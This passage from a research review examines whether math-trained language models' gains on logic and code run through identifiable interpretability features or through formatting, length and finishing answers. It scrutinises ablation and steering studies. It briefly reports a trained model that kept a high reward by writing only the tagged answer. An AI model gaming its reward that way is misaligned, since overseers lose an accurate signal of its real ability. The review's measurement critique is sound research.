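| With the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| With both groups | 8.2 |

Separately, the two groups added at most 1.7 to the hybrid's rate, but together they raised it to 8.2. An interaction this large makes separate shares misleading. Changing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

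Removing both groups cut answer length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC23 (an easier competition than the AIME) and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26 to 20 percent on the 2025 AIME. With 30 problems and ten answers to each, a 6-point drop is only about 1.7 standard errors, even if all the answers are independent. If the drop is real, it is 29 percent of the adapted model's 21-point lead over the hybrid.

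The features also affected the distilled model. Subtracting their full contribution made its text incoherent, but subtracting half shortened its answers and reduced accuracy only slightly. The most noticeable habit that training added can therefore depend on a small set of features that contribute little to the accuracy gain.

The tests included no programming or logic benchmark, but the method could be used to study a coding gain. A researcher would train an adapter on a base model and its math-trained version, select features by their activation on math problems, and zero them while the model writes programs. Testing the hybrid on code first would take little effort. If the hybrid had most of the coding gain, the gain would run mainly through attention, where the adapter has no features.

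### Choosing a dictionary for math and code

A BatchTopK crosscoder with the additional loss on the change seems the best choice for a first estimate of the mediated share across domains. It includes the base model's level of each feature, which a difference SAE discards, and it is less likely than a pooled dictionary to miss a small change. It also works on the whole residual stream, so its features can capture earlier layers' attention changes, which an adapter would leave out.

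The crosscoder's training text should include math, code and logic problems as well as ordinary text, all run through both models. If the text contained only math, the crosscoder might miss directions needed for code. The training text must not include the test problems.

Before running accuracy tests, the researcher should calculate the unexplained fraction of the change on code. If a pooled dictionary leaves about the same fraction unexplained as the crosscoder, the pooled dictionary is better because its features have a separate activation in each model and are easier to reset. If the fraction is high for both, the experiment can still measure how much of the gain runs through the error, but the researcher won't be able to trace most of that part to identifiable features.

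If resetting the whole vector at the crosscoder's layer to its base value leaves much of the coding gain in place, an adapter becomes more useful, because it covers the MLP changes in every layer.

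## Evidence from math-trained models on question answering and logic tests

Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the gain outside math runs through particular features. They zeroed features in math-trained models and amplified them in base models. Their tests cover science, medicine, everyday knowledge and logic, but not programming.

### Two kinds of training on the same problems

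The starting models were Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and the training data were 47,000 math problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled. One copy of each model was trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. Another was trained with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the incorrect solutions removed. For each copy, training made one pass through the problems and could change all the weights.

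The table shows accuracy in percent. MATH-500 is the only math test in it.

| Model | MATH-500 | OpenBookQA (science) | CommonsenseQA | HeadQA (medicine) | SciQ (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 31.7 | 78.5 | 36.0 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| with reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 32.7 | 89.5 | 39.3 |
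| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 28.4 | 77.6 | 33.7 | 86.9 | 41.9 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 79.4 | 37.0 |
| with reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 32.8 | 76.1 | 36.1 | 90.7 | 42.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised nine of the ten scores outside math, while supervised fine-tuning lowered nine of the ten. But only two of the gains from reinforcement learning were above 5 points. The 3.6-point gain of Qwen3-4B-Base on OpenBookQA could be noise. That test has 500 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of almost 3 points if their errors are independent.

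Qwen3-4B-Base's 30-point gain on CommonsenseQA is certainly not noise, but the model started at only 20.1 percent. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, so a model that always picked the same letter would score about 20 percent. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 percent without any math training. The smaller model probably had trouble with the test's format, which can affect scores a great deal. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on CommonsenseQA in two ways. The models averaged 69.4 percent when they chose a letter from a list and 39.7 percent when each answer's text was scored by its probability.

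Both methods compare the probabilities of fixed options, so the model doesn't write out any reasoning. Shi and colleagues' general tests appear to work this way too. They ran the tests with lm-evaluation-harness, a standard testing program whose manual, *Task Configuration Reference*, gives SciQ as its example of a multiple-choice task rather than a text-generation task. In tests of this kind, an edit to the features can change which option is most probable, but not by changing any written reasoning.

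### Few features specific to reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, using 200 million tokens each of general text and of reasoning about math, science and code. They compared the size of each feature's direction in the trained model with its size in the base model. Most features were about equally large in both. After supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number of features had directions more than four times as large as in the base model, and some had almost disappeared. Reinforcement learning produced very few changes of either kind.

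A crosscoder covering all three models (the base model and its two trained versions) showed the same pattern, as did repeating the training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's features and changes their weight. If so, the mediated share would be easier to measure, because features that exist in both the base and trained models are easier to reset.

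The training setup may explain part of the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher, which could account for some of the larger change. It also made only one pass through the data, which may be too little to judge it by. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer after short training but got a different result after longer training. It also cites evidence that the source and composition of the worked solutions can change the size of the gap. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines that question with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base.

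The low count for reinforcement learning may be too low, because a crosscoder can miss small changes, and Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the output, well past the middle layer. The crosscoders also used the original sparsity penalty, which tends to make shared features look specific to one model, but that bias would raise the count, not lower it.

Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to the trained model settled early in supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the top 50 kept changing almost until the end. They compared five checkpoints, each with its own crosscoder. They warn that a feature number in one crosscoder doesn't correspond to the same number in another, but they don't explain how they matched features across the five. Even with perfect matching, the top 50 would change a lot if hardly any features had become specific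 to the trained model, because small fluctuations would then determine the ranking.

### Choosing features from newly solved problems

To find the features behind the gains, they took the problems in each test that the base model got wrong and the math-trained model got right. They call these generalization-critical samples. For each feature k they calculated

$$\mathrm{Score}_k = \text{average over these problems of } \left[f_k^{\text{math-trained}} - f_k^{\text{base}}\right]$$

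where f is the feature's activation at the last token of the problem. A feature passed on a given test if its score was above 20 percent of the highest score on that test. If the top feature rose by 2.0 on average, for example, the others needed a rise of more than 0.4. The final set contains only the features that passed on all five general tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

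Unlike earlier work, this method doesn't depend on a list of reasoning words. Shi and colleagues consider this an advantage because, they argue, a feature behind a general ability shouldn't be tied to particular words. The feature sets for different tests overlapped heavily, in some cases by more than 80 percent, which they take as a sign that the features aren't specific to one subject.

Such an overlap could also come from an imbalance within the crosscoder. A crosscoder normally computes one activation per feature by adding the contributions of all its models. To get separate activations, Shi and colleagues passed each model's vector through that model's part of the encoder, but the crosscoder's training doesn't force the parts to contribute equally. If the two models have identical vectors, the math-trained part contributes 1.2, the base part contributes 0.8, and the bias is −0.5, then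 the activations are 0.7 and 0.3. The feature gets a score of 0.4 although the math training changed nothing. An imbalance like this would show up on every test.

A feature could also pass because it rises on all text, including problems that the math-trained model still gets wrong. The paper doesn't report the same score for problems that both models fail, which would show how specific the chosen features are to newly solved problems.

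### Removing and amplifying the features

Shi and colleagues set the chosen features to zero in the math-trained models and to 3.0, a fixed value meant to be large, in the base models. They ran both experiments on newly solved problems from the five tests and from two others they had not used to choose the features: LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning about short passages, and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks.

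The table gives the percentage of newly solved problems that the math-trained model got wrong after zeroing and the percentage that the base model got right after amplification.

| Test | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
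| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (unseen) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (unseen) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues take the losses as evidence that the features are necessary for generalization. From the gains, they infer that the base model already has the knowledge it needs and the circuits for using it, but that these circuits don't normally become active. On this view, math training strengthens a small set of control features, and the same features activate the circuits for medicine, logic and everyday physics.

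The results give this account some support. A small set of features affected the answers in both models and on all seven tests, and zeroing and amplifying those features moved the answers in the directions the account predicts. The LogiQA and PIQA results are the strongest evidence, since features fitted to the first five tests might well have had no effect on these two. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder may not capture every structure that matters.

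They don't claim to have measured what fraction of the gain comes from a switch. Their account doesn't depend on that fraction, because a switch could exist whether it produced a tenth of the improvement or nearly all of it.

### Reading the numbers as shares

Shi and colleagues chose the newly solved problems so that the base model scores 0 percent and the math-trained model scores 100 percent, which makes the total effect on this set 100 points. Zeroing the features on LogiQA lowers the math-trained Qwen3-4B from 100 to 75.5 percent, which looks like a reset share of 24.5 percent. Amplifying them raises the base model from 0 to 23.3 percent, which looks like an insertion share of 23.3 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, both figures are 24.0 percent.

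About a quarter of the new LogiQA successes seem to depend on 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Across all seven tests, the losses range from 11.8 to 46.2 percent, with a median of about 24 percent.

These are shares of newly solved problems, not of the net gain in accuracy. Converting them requires the number of selected problems and the effect of the edit on all the other problems, and the paper reports neither. On OpenBookQA, the result depends heavily on the number of selected problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 142 to 164 correct answers out of 500, a net gain of 22. The percentages of 21.9 and 12.5 can both come from one set of problems only if it contains 32 problems or a multiple of 32. If there were 32, zeroing the features made the model miss 7 of them, equal to 32 percent of the net gain. If there were 64, it missed 14, or 64 percent, and if there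 were 96, it missed 21, or 95 percent. These figures assume that zeroing the features left every other answer unchanged.

The conversion isn't possible for LogiQA because the paper gives no overall score before or after training. Math training could have raised the models' LogiQA accuracy, lowered it or left it unchanged, and there would be newly solved problems in all three cases.

This concern arises in practice on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 77.6 to 76.1 percent, or about 18 fewer correct answers out of 1,221. The model still solved some problems it had previously missed, and zeroing the features made it fail 24.4 percent of them. That share is almost the same as on LogiQA, even though CommonsenseQA had no overall gain to explain.

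A useful check would be to zero the features on the opposite set, the problems that the base model solved and the math-trained model failed. If the features improve the model's answers, zeroing them should correct few of these failures. If it corrected a quarter of them as well, the features would be responsible for changes in answers generally, both good and bad.

### Problems solved by luck

Some newly solved problems were probably solved by chance. When two options have nearly the same probability, any small change to the weights can switch the model's answer to the right one. Qwen3-4B scored 23.6 percent on OpenBookQA before math training and 27.2 percent after it, and neither figure is clearly different from the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. If two models guessed independently at those rates, the second would solve about 104 problems that the first failed, and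 all of them would count as generalization-critical.

Such answers are also easy to lose again. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Compression often left accuracy almost unchanged but changed many individual answers, mostly where the two best options were close. With three kinds of 4-bit compression, Llama-2-7B-chat changed between 8.5 and 12.8 percent of its correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and between 14.9 and 19.9 percent of its wrong ones. Compression doesn't target any particular feature, and a set of newly solved problems probably contains more near ties than a whole test does, so an untargeted change to the model might undo more than a tenth of the new correct answers.

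Suppose that 50 of 150 newly solved LogiQA problems are near ties, and that any edit of this size would reverse half of those. Suppose also that 10 of the other 100 successes depend on the features. Zeroing the features would then lose 25 + 10 = 35 problems, or 23 percent of the 150. That would be close to the reported result, even though only a tenth of the successes that are not near ties depend on the features.

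The amplification results have the same weakness, but more severely. The base model got every selected problem wrong, so changing an answer could not lower the score. On a four-option test like LogiQA, if an edit changed every answer to one of the other three options at random, a third of the new answers would be right. The LogiQA gains of 23.3 and 24.0 percent are below that. PIQA has only two options, so every changed answer is correct, and the gains of 28.2 and 32.9 percent measure only how many answers changed.

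Dutta and colleagues point out that the chance of landing on the right answer is usually somewhat better than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. The chance should be even higher here, because math training was enough to make the model choose the right option on these problems. Even the gain of 55.6 percent on SciQ is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary edit would have achieved.

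### The missing random control

Shi and colleagues report no experiment with randomly chosen features. Hoang and Chatterjee ran one in a study of features that a model uses to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They compared removing each chosen set of features with removing 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire. In one case, removing nine chosen features lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6 percent on average. Accuracy started at 100 percent, as it does on newly solved problems, so the control shows directly how much of the loss comes from disturbing the model. The 24-point loss on LogiQA would be strong evidence that the chosen features matter if removing random features lowered accuracy by 6 points, but weak evidence if it lowered accuracy by 20.

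Fujisawa and Kondo ran a similar test on a math-trained Qwen3-4B in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They trained the model with GRPO and LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then selected features that seemed specific to one of the two models the crosscoder compared. Similar features appeared when they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start, so the features were not just products of a single training run. But removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random control of matched magnitude.

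That doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who used a different kind of training and selected features by how their activation changed on newly solved problems. The ablation also covered only 100 problems, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the ablation shows that a reproducible difference between a base model and its math-trained version can have no visible effect on the answers.

### What the edits leave out

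The features in Shi and colleagues' experiment also don't quite match the ones whose share of the gain is in question. Shi and colleagues selected features that rose on newly solved science, medical and commonsense problems, without using math problems. For the first five tests, they chose and tested the features on the same newly solved problems. LogiQA and PIQA avoid that overlap, but they are multiple-choice tests like the other five. A feature that helps a model pick an option from a list could be selected on all five tests and then work on both new ones, whether or not it has anything to do with solving equations.

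Zeroing the features can also reduce accuracy more than resetting them to their base values would, and amplification sets them to 3.0, which is not the activation that math training produced. That setting could be far above the trained activation on one problem and close to it on another. The near agreement between zeroing and amplification on LogiQA is therefore not evidence that the two shares are equal, or that the features act independently of the other weight changes.

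The paper also doesn't specify whether the edits covered every token or only the last one, or whether they kept the reconstruction error. Dropping that error can lower accuracy by itself.

Most of these problems would make the share look too large, but others would make it look too small. Shi and colleagues edited one layer, so later layers with math-trained weights could partly rebuild what they removed. They also kept only features that passed on all five tests, and left out any that served logic alone. The true share for LogiQA could therefore be above or below a quarter.

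There is no estimate for coding, but researchers could produce one using existing materials. Shi and colleagues published their code and trained their crosscoders partly on text about programming. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, for which Huan and colleagues found a clear coding gain, by choosing features on math problems and resetting them while the model writes programs.

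## Whether the mediated gain is reasoning or formatting

Suppose that resetting the strengthened features removes 7 of the 10 points that math training added to a coding score. The training may have improved some kind of reasoning that math and code share, but the features could also account for those 7 points by changing how the model presents its answers.

### From a mediated share to shared reasoning

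Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Math training strengthened a set of features.
2. Returning those features to their base-model values removes most of the coding or logic gain.
3. Therefore most of the gain passes through features that math training strengthened.
4. Therefore math and code (or logic) share reasoning that math training improved.

Step 3 follows from the first two if the edits change only the features they target. Step 4 also requires that the features serve the same function in both domains and that this function is reasoning. Measuring the mediated share of the gain doesn't test either of these premises.

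The gain has at least three rival explanations. The features might make the model put its answer where the grading program reads it. They might make the model write more, which gives it more space to work through the problem. Or they might make it more likely to finish a solution instead of stopping partway. Math training could strengthen any of these habits and thereby raise a coding score, and resetting the features would then remove the gain. In all three cases, steps 1 to 3 would be true and step 4 would be false or unsupported.

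### Strict and lenient grading

Du and colleagues, who call their method Fixed-SAE Track, offer the most direct evidence on answer format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required a correct number inside a wrapper (an answer tag or a LaTeX box). They then graded each solution in three ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires both the correct answer and the wrapper. For lenient accuracy, they graded the answer in a box if there was one, then the answer in a tag, and otherwise the last number in the text. The tag rate is the fraction of solutions with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct.

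The three are related by

$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

For the base model, the right-hand side is 0.275 × 0.092, or 0.025. For the math-trained model, it is 0.308 × 0.533, or 0.164. Changing only the tag rate would have raised the product to 0.147, which accounts for 87 percent of the increase. Changing only lenient accuracy would have raised it to 0.028. The formula assumes that correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to have a wrapper. This isn't quite true of the base model, whose measured strict accuracy of 0.050 is twice the product.

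In a worked example from Du and colleagues' appendix, the base model correctly calculates that the answer to a word problem about DVDs is 7, but gets no credit because it doesn't put the answer in the required tag. The math-trained model does essentially the same arithmetic, adds the tag and gets the point.

### What steering recovered

Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features cause this change by adding the features' directions to the base model at layer 27, near the output. They describe four of the features in detail. One fires on arithmetic operators, one at the edges of LaTeX formulas, one at paragraph and step breaks, and one where a new reasoning step begins. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems.

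| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base, steered at strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Base, steered at strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Base, steered at strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Math-trained | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Du and colleagues report in their abstract that steering recovered around 80 percent of the gain, but they don't show how they calculated this, and the numbers in the table don't yield it. At strength 10, steering added 17 strictly correct answers, 113 percent of the 15 that math training added. On lenient accuracy, it added 7, or 175 percent of the 4 that training added.

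These percentages are imprecise. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the strict share runs from roughly 50 to 290 percent, so the data are compatible with 80 percent and with almost any other large share. The lenient gain from training is too small to give a meaningful share. Using strength 10, the best of the four settings, also favors steering.

In the row for strength 15, the steered model solved fewer problems than the base model under lenient grading (24 against 33) but scored more than twice as high under strict grading. A researcher who saw only the strict score would have reported a large improvement, even though the model had become worse at math.

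Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak, so the effect is specific to these features. Du and colleagues conclude that short reinforcement learning mostly makes it easier for the grader to find answers the model could already compute, and the strict and lenient scores support that. Calling the features themselves "formatting" is more of a judgment, because the feature with the largest listed increases in activation fires on arithmetic operators, which are part of the calculation as well as its layout.

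A feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the three features that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary text. Accuracy on AIME problems stayed at 26.7 percent with one feature and fell to 20.0 and 10.0 percent with the other two. By contrast, features that looked like formatting raised Du and colleagues' strict score.

The choice of layer may also favor formatting. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added at one layer, leaving the base model unchanged. The vector at the last layer mostly changed the first word of the answer, making "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector at the second-to-last layer favored process words and structural symbols. Edits this close to the output affect little later computation, except by changing the text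 that the model reads as it continues. A model that begins with "Step" may then work through a problem it would otherwise have guessed at. In that case, a formatting feature would improve the reasoning and raise lenient accuracy too.

### Gains on other tests

Du and colleagues also graded five math-trained models both ways on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The table gives changes from the base model in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO.

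| Training problems and algorithm | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, lenient | MATH-500, strict | MATH-500, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GRPO | +23 | +5 | +13 | +3 |
| MATH, GRPO | +14 | +8 | +6 | −1 |
| Harder MATH problems, GRPO | +12 | +5 | +9 | +4 |
| Both datasets, GRPO | +23 | +10 | +12 | −1 |
| Harder MATH problems, REINFORCE | +2 | +1 | +4 | −2 |

Du and colleagues conclude from the first row that the transfer is primarily format, because training on GSM8K added 13 points on MATH-500 under strict grading but only 3 under lenient grading. In the other direction, training on MATH added 14 points on GSM8K under strict grading and 8 under lenient grading, so more than half of that gain is not explained by format.

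A larger experiment found an even bigger format effect within one dataset. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) report that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score on 1,319 GSM8K problems from 11.1 to 75.4 percent, but its lenient score by only 4.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the strict score rose from 77.7 to 91.6 percent and the lenient score fell by 0.2 points.

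The same thing happens outside math. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took the outputs of released base models and their reinforcement-trained versions and graded them twice without running the models again. The first grading used answer extractors from public code, several of which look in a LaTeX box first. The second used one extractor that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. The part of the gain that disappears is the format share:

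$$\text{format share} = \frac{\text{gain with the first extractor} - \text{gain with the second}}{\text{gain with the first extractor}}$$

For one model on ARC-Challenge, the gain fell from 30.6 to 9.8 points, so formatting accounted for 68 percent of it. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests, formatting accounted for 82 percent of the gain. Language models that reviewed a sample of the answers put the share at 77 percent. They were not given the answer key or told which model had written each answer.

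The format share varies with the model, grader and prompt. On a 32B model trained with a different recipe, it was about 2 percent, because the base model already used the box when asked. With one public extractor that also reads letters in the text, the share was 56 percent on the comparisons that showed a clear gain. A different prompt lowered the share for one pair on one test from above 85 percent to 31 percent. Lyu did not test code, and the result for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which includes logic tasks, was too unstable to quote.

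This problem probably doesn't affect the LogiQA result from Shi and colleagues, because their tests don't appear to involve a written answer that an extractor could miss.

### Longer training and reachable answers

Format did not account for the whole gain when Du and colleagues trained for longer. They found that their first run had appeared to plateau because its learning rate shrank toward zero. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, strict accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.050 in the base model, and the tag rate reached 0.983. Lenient accuracy, which ignores format, rose from 0.300 to 0.408, a gain of about 11 percentage points compared with 36 under strict grading.

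They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain under lenient scoring is 13 problems. That is about 1.8 standard errors if the scores are independent, so the gain could still be noise. They did not steer or reset the features behind this gain. Steering the features in the other experiment reproduced the effect of the short run, but no one has measured how much of the later gain depends on those features.

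In another experiment, Du and colleagues tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that training seemed to teach it to solve. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved 23.5 percent of the problems with one sample, 78 percent with eight and all 29 with 64.

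In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a problem reachable if a search with a fixed budget finds the right answer, and realized if the model gives that answer when used normally. All 29 problems were reachable before training, and training made them realized.

That is good evidence that training did not create these solutions from nothing, at least on an easy test. With 29 problems, the true share of unreachable ones could still be as high as 10 percent. But the result doesn't distinguish reasoning from formatting. A model that used to solve a problem on one attempt in four and now solves it reliably may have become better at avoiding mistakes, which most people would call better reasoning. It may also have become better at putting a correct answer in the format the grader accepts, and the experiment's description doesn't specify which grader Du and colleagues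 used.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is another way to estimate how much of the gain came from abilities the base model already had. On GSM8K, such examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the trained model's 76.0 percent without them. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while the trained model reached 61.4. The examples recovered 97 percent of the gain on the easier test but only 36 percent on the harder one. The 36 percent figure may be too low, because the same examples reduced the trained model's MATH-500 score by 16 points.

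### Arithmetic features that the model needs

Du and colleagues also found a small set of features, which they call R, that seem to take part in calculation. They looked for features that were active in the base model's rare correct solutions, responded more to hard math prompts than to trivial ones, grew stronger on four math datasets, and were prominent late in a solution.

Removing R from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Removing a set of format features changed lenient accuracy by no more than 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The model without R still wrote what looked like orderly reasoning but used the wrong numbers, whereas removing the format features changed the layout and left the answer correct.

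This is what a reasoning feature should do under the first test of mediation, but R fails the second. Adding its directions to the base model did not reproduce the gain. Holding its activations at a chosen level worked slightly better, adding 6 points. Training added about 34, so the insertion share is about 18 percent. In the matching experiments, removing R lowered the trained model's score by 34 to 37 points, as much as the whole gain. Because these experiments removed R completely instead of resetting it, part of that loss must be ability that the base model already had.

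Du and colleagues suggest that R is a state the model has to maintain while it works. R stays active throughout the solution in the trained model but fades in the base model. Inserting R's values from a parallel run of the trained model might therefore recover more of the gain than holding R at a constant level did. The gap could also come from R's interaction with the other weight changes.

The study's only test on logic also used R. These features fire on the text of BBH logical-deduction problems, but removing them left accuracy essentially unchanged on those problems and on ARC-Challenge, and lowered it by about 2 points on MMLU. A feature can therefore grow stronger in math training, matter for math, and be active on logic problems without contributing to the logic answers. At least for R, this activity doesn't show that math and logic share reasoning. Du and colleagues don't report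 whether training had improved the model's logic score, so there may have been no gain for R to mediate. Their ablation results were also clear for the 1.5B model but inconclusive for the 3B and 7B models.

### Steering at the right moments

Timing may explain why a constant push recovers so little. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution and a trained model decides when to steer it. The method has three parts:

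1. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, sorts the sentences of the trained model's solutions into kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind of step, the researchers learn a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the trained model would have written.
3. While the hybrid writes, the trained model runs alongside. Where the two models prefer different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a kind of step and the base model gets the matching vector.

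The table shows the share of the gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid closed. The trained models are the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models.

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |

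The average is 76 percent, with steering on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report about 11 percent for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The four distilled models in their table average 8.5 percent, and the average matches the reported 11 only if it includes a fifth model that had both kinds of training.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps the base model can already perform. Controls on two of the models support the view that timing and direction matter. The full method closed about 77 percent of the gap, steering toward a random kind of step closed 20 to 28 percent, and random vectors made the models worse. A language model graded the answers and agreed closely with human graders, so a missing wrapper is a less likely explanation here than in Du and colleagues' strict scores.

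The 76 percent does not measure the share of the gain that runs through features the training strengthened, because Venhoff and colleagues did not select such features and trained the vectors to imitate the trained model's next token. The trained model also helps with every solution by choosing where and how to steer. At 7B and 32B, where the gains on harder problems are large, the hybrid recovers only about half to 60 percent of those gains.

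Some rival explanations also remain possible. Every model had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so a vector that helps the base model reach a conclusion within that limit would raise accuracy without improving any individual step. The published controls remove parts of the method but don't separate one kind of step from another. All three tests cover math, and according to the paper, its categories lean toward math too, which makes other domains hard to evaluate.

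### Finished solutions and longer ones

A model's tendency to finish its solutions is hard to distinguish from good reasoning because the reward favors both. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from GRPO training. A selected subset of the features cleanly separated the two groups.

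The high-reward and low-reward solutions also differed in format and length. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. All of the high-reward solutions closed their reasoning block, compared with 83 percent of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 words for low-reward ones.

A classifier given only the length and whether the block and box were present reached an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Length alone gave 0.60, and a classifier that used the words of the solutions reached about 0.84. An ordinary autoencoder trained on general text showed no separation, which suggests that the first autoencoder had partly fitted its own training examples.

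Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects solution completeness. The evidence for "most" is mixed. The AUC of 0.70 has a reported spread of 0.20, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the answer and structure cues. The remaining differences in wording could reflect reasoning quality or different kinds of problem. The study shows that a feature can track reward by tracking completeness, but it has no causal test of whether any feature raises accuracy that way.

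Du and colleagues' results suggest how an improvement in finishing answers could carry over from math to code or logic. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the features that training weakened most fire on garbled characters, stray Chinese text, leaked code and runaway line breaks. A model that lapses into such output less often will complete more answers in every domain, even if algebra and programming share no reasoning.

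Length is a separate explanation, since a model can write a long solution and never finish it, or give an answer quickly with no reasoning. One of Du and colleagues' heavily trained models cut its solutions on the training problems from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high, because it had learned to write only the tagged answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems. Hu and colleagues' results on hesitation features in their adapters also showed that removing a habit can halve the length of answers with little effect on accuracy.

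### Separating the explanations in code

Code has an advantage over multiple-choice questions because a program that passes good tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. But a correct program can still fail because of its format, for example if the function has the wrong name.

The easiest check is to save the outputs of all four models in the mediation analysis and grade them twice. The strict grader accepts only the expected format, while the lenient one searches the whole answer for a program, repairs the function name and adds missing imports. If resetting the features lowers the score by 7 points under strict grading and 2 under lenient grading, 5 of the 7 points are probably due to formatting. The indirect and total effects must come from the same grader, or the mediated share will compare two different gains.

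In the invented example from earlier, the reset made the math-trained model fail 50 coding problems it had solved. A researcher could sort those 50 answers into those that contain no program, those that break off before the end, those that crash, and those that run but return the wrong output. If 40 are in the first two groups, the features mainly help the model produce a complete program. If 40 run but return the wrong output, answer format and unfinished text can't explain most of the loss. The 15 problems that the reset repaired need to be sorted in the same way.

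A more controlled version starts every answer with the first line of the required function and lets the model write only the body, so all four models begin in the right format. The researcher has to measure the total effect again under this condition, because some of the original gain may have come from better formatting.

To test for unfinished answers, the researcher can raise the token limit until almost no answer reaches it. This is better than the simpler method of keeping only the problems that all four models finish, because training and resetting both affect which problems a model finishes, and the remaining problems are likely to be easy. Testing for length is harder. One option is to ask the base model for more detailed solutions until its answers are as long as the trained model's. If its coding accuracy rises by as much as math training raised it, length is enough to explain the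 gain, although the extra text may also contain extra reasoning.

### Separating them in logic

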